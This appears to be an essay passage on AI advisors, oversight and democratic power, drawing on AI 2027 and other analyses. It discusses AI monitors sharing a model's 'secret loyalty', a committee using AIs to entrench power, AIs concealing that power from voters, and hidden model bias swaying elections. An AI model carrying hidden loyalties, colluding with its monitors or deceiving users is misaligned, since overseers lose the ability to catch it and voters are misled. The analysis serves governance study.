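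Monitoring is meant for capabilities too powerful to use unobserved. A president who asked how to disable his opponents' computers would know that other officials could read the conversation. But an advisor can produce far more text than people can read, so the monitors need AI too. If they all use copies of the advisor's model, those copies could share any secret loyalty it has. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would reduce this risk. Monitoring also makes secrets harder to keep, and a delegation at a treaty conference can't let many people read the worst terms it would accept.

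### What the Oversight Committee's rules protect

In the slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee applies versions of these safeguards to itself. Every member has to approve any change to the document setting out the AIs' goals, and the AIs are not supposed to help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future models. An order formally approved by the Committee outranks an order from any one leader. All the members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the models, so a member who asked for help removing a colleague would have to assume that the colleague would read the request.

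The 2028 election is the first real test of the rules, since Safer-3 could be the world's best campaign advisor. The logs prevent any Committee member from secretly using it to help a favourite candidate. Some members say the sitting government should be able to ask it which policies people want, since this would also benefit the public. Others reply that the same argument applies to the government's opponents. The Committee gives both major parties the same access, partly out of idealism and partly because somebody might tell the press if it didn't. If the President gets advice on handling a crisis, the opposition candidate can get it too, and can stop him from taking all the credit.

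This works because the members support different candidates and don't trust one another. The rules protect members from each other much better than they protect outsiders from the Committee. The access agreement covers only the two major parties and doesn't give Congress or the courts access to the logs. Safer-4 tells the White House the real terms of the July treaty, but the public never learns them.

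When voters ask who controls the AIs, the Vice President refers to a group of experts but gives no details. His opponent wants Congress to be in charge. The Vice President answers that Congress would be much too slow, and most of the public accepts this. The speed of events is the main argument for giving leaders AI advisors, and here it is also used as an argument against putting elected representatives in charge of them. Voters can choose between two equally well-advised candidates but have no say in who controls the advisor.

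According to *AI 2027*, the Committee can't keep this much power indefinitely without interfering in democratic politics, because the public will eventually understand the arrangement and demand a change. Members who want to share power might go to the press or to Congress, and if the Committee is split, nobody can use all the AIs against them. Congress, and perhaps the whole public, could then share control.

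But the Committee's members might prefer to keep their power. Some are ambitious, and others may fear that superintelligent investigators would discover crimes from their past. Their advisor could make the decision easier by finding a plan that was peaceful, looked democratic and had almost no risk of failure. Kokotajlo and his co-authors consider both outcomes plausible. They compare the Committee to the "Conditioners" in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, rulers who can "cut out all posterity in what shape they please." By 2030 the members probably know whether their hold on power is secure, even if nobody outside can tell.

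### Losing judgement without a coup

People could also lose control of decisions without anyone seizing power. Suppose a minister overrules her advisor ten times in a year, and the advisor turns out to be right nine times. She would do better to stop overruling it, and because that decision is reasonable, this isn't automation bias. But her successor, who has always followed the advice, may never learn to recognise when it is wrong. The loss appears only later, when the advisor makes an important mistake and nobody in the ministry can spot it.

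*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that something similar could happen to whole societies. People influence institutions through votes and purchases, but also because institutions can't function without them. A government needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so it has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. As AI replaces people, a country could keep holding elections while its government had less and less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Changes in one area could speed up changes in another, for example if companies that no longer needed workers used their wealth to influence the law.

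MacAskill expects people to hand over more and more decisions to AI as they come to trust it over several years. Many have no strong views on a question and will be happy for an advisor to guide them. He told Wiblin that AI would eventually advise heads of state and be ordinary people's closest confidant, including on how to vote. At present, a handful of companies decide how these systems use their discretion. Wiblin added that only a handful of people inside those companies might be making these decisions.

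With so few models, even a small bias could matter a great deal. Human advisors are biased too, but in different directions, so their biases partly cancel out. If 10 million undecided voters asked the same model which candidate suited them, a bias that changed 2 per cent of their votes would move 200,000 votes in one direction. The company that built the model might not have intended the bias or even know about it.

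The evidence for MacAskill's prediction about future habits is still thin. He points out that millions of people already ask AI for political information, therapy and advice on how to act. This shows that they want the advice, but not that they have stopped judging it for themselves. Governments could also try to preserve ministers' judgment by requiring them to write down their own answers before reading the advisor's, much as airline pilots practise flying by hand. Ministers would find this practice hardest to keep up in an emergency, and it would feel more like a waste of time as the advisor improved.

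### What citizens could do with the same advice

Good AI advice may help ordinary citizens more than a president, who already has a large staff. A local reporter could have an AI read the whole defence budget overnight, and a family could appeal against a wrong tax bill without paying a lawyer. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect that cheap AI would by default help people find out who really runs their country. This is partly why they think the Committee would eventually have to either give up its power or use its control of the AIs to subvert democracy.

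Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, consider what AI could do for both citizens and the state. They focus mainly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. They suggest that AGI could improve on a system in which one member of parliament speaks for a whole constituency. AI agents could also gather information, negotiate and enforce agreements for people who can't afford to do so now. For example, thousands of households near a polluting factory might agree on terms with its owner, even if organising them would once have cost more than the settlement was worth.

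Bullock and colleagues borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. A society in the corridor is free because its state is strong enough to keep order and provide services, and its public is strong enough to restrain the state. A state that becomes too powerful is a "despotic Leviathan" that suppresses freedom, while one that becomes too weak is an "absent Leviathan" that can't protect anyone's rights. The state and the public both keep trying to gain power, and new technology can suddenly strengthen one of them, so a country can leave the corridor in either direction.

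Governments can regulate only what they can measure. AGI could greatly strengthen them by letting them follow individual behaviour in real time and predict threats before they appear. But if everyone had the same abilities, private groups could overwhelm the state. For example, if a city wanted to build a flood barrier, 500 opponents could each use an AI to file a different expert legal challenge. Every challenge might be legitimate, but together they could delay the barrier until after the flood. Giving everyone unlimited access is therefore not enough to deal with the risks of a powerful government. Bullock and colleagues accept that public safety may justify carefully considered limits on who can use the most advanced coordination tools.

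Their history of democracy suggests another limit to what advice can do for citizens. They cite Sam van Noort, who argued that manufacturing employment makes democracy more likely because it makes mass protest more likely and more costly to suppress. Factory workers had power partly because the economy depended on them. In *AI 2027*'s account of 2029, AIs and robots will soon do almost all the work, and governments will get nearly all their revenue from AI companies. Kokotajlo and his co-authors compare this to a poor country on top of a giant oil field. Even if a superintelligent advisor helped citizens plan a general strike perfectly, the government could ignore it because it would no longer need their work.

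Wide access to advice will therefore probably help citizens most in the early years, while governments still depend on their work and taxes. Citizens could use that time to win legal rights and some control over AI. They would also need advisors that the government could not secretly alter. The Committee could allow the public to use only AIs that concealed how much power the Committee had, and voters who relied on these AIs might never think to ask about it.

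Bullock and colleagues don't claim to know which danger is greater, since the outcome depends on who uses the technology and how. They recommend privacy protections and other technical safeguards, institutions that keep meaningful human oversight, and new ways for citizens to take part in government. One way to apply the corridor idea would be to give the public a matching power whenever the state gains one. If a tax office used AI to examine everyone's accounts, taxpayers could get an equally capable AI advisor from an independent supplier to challenge the office's decisions, and a human official would have to hear the appeal.
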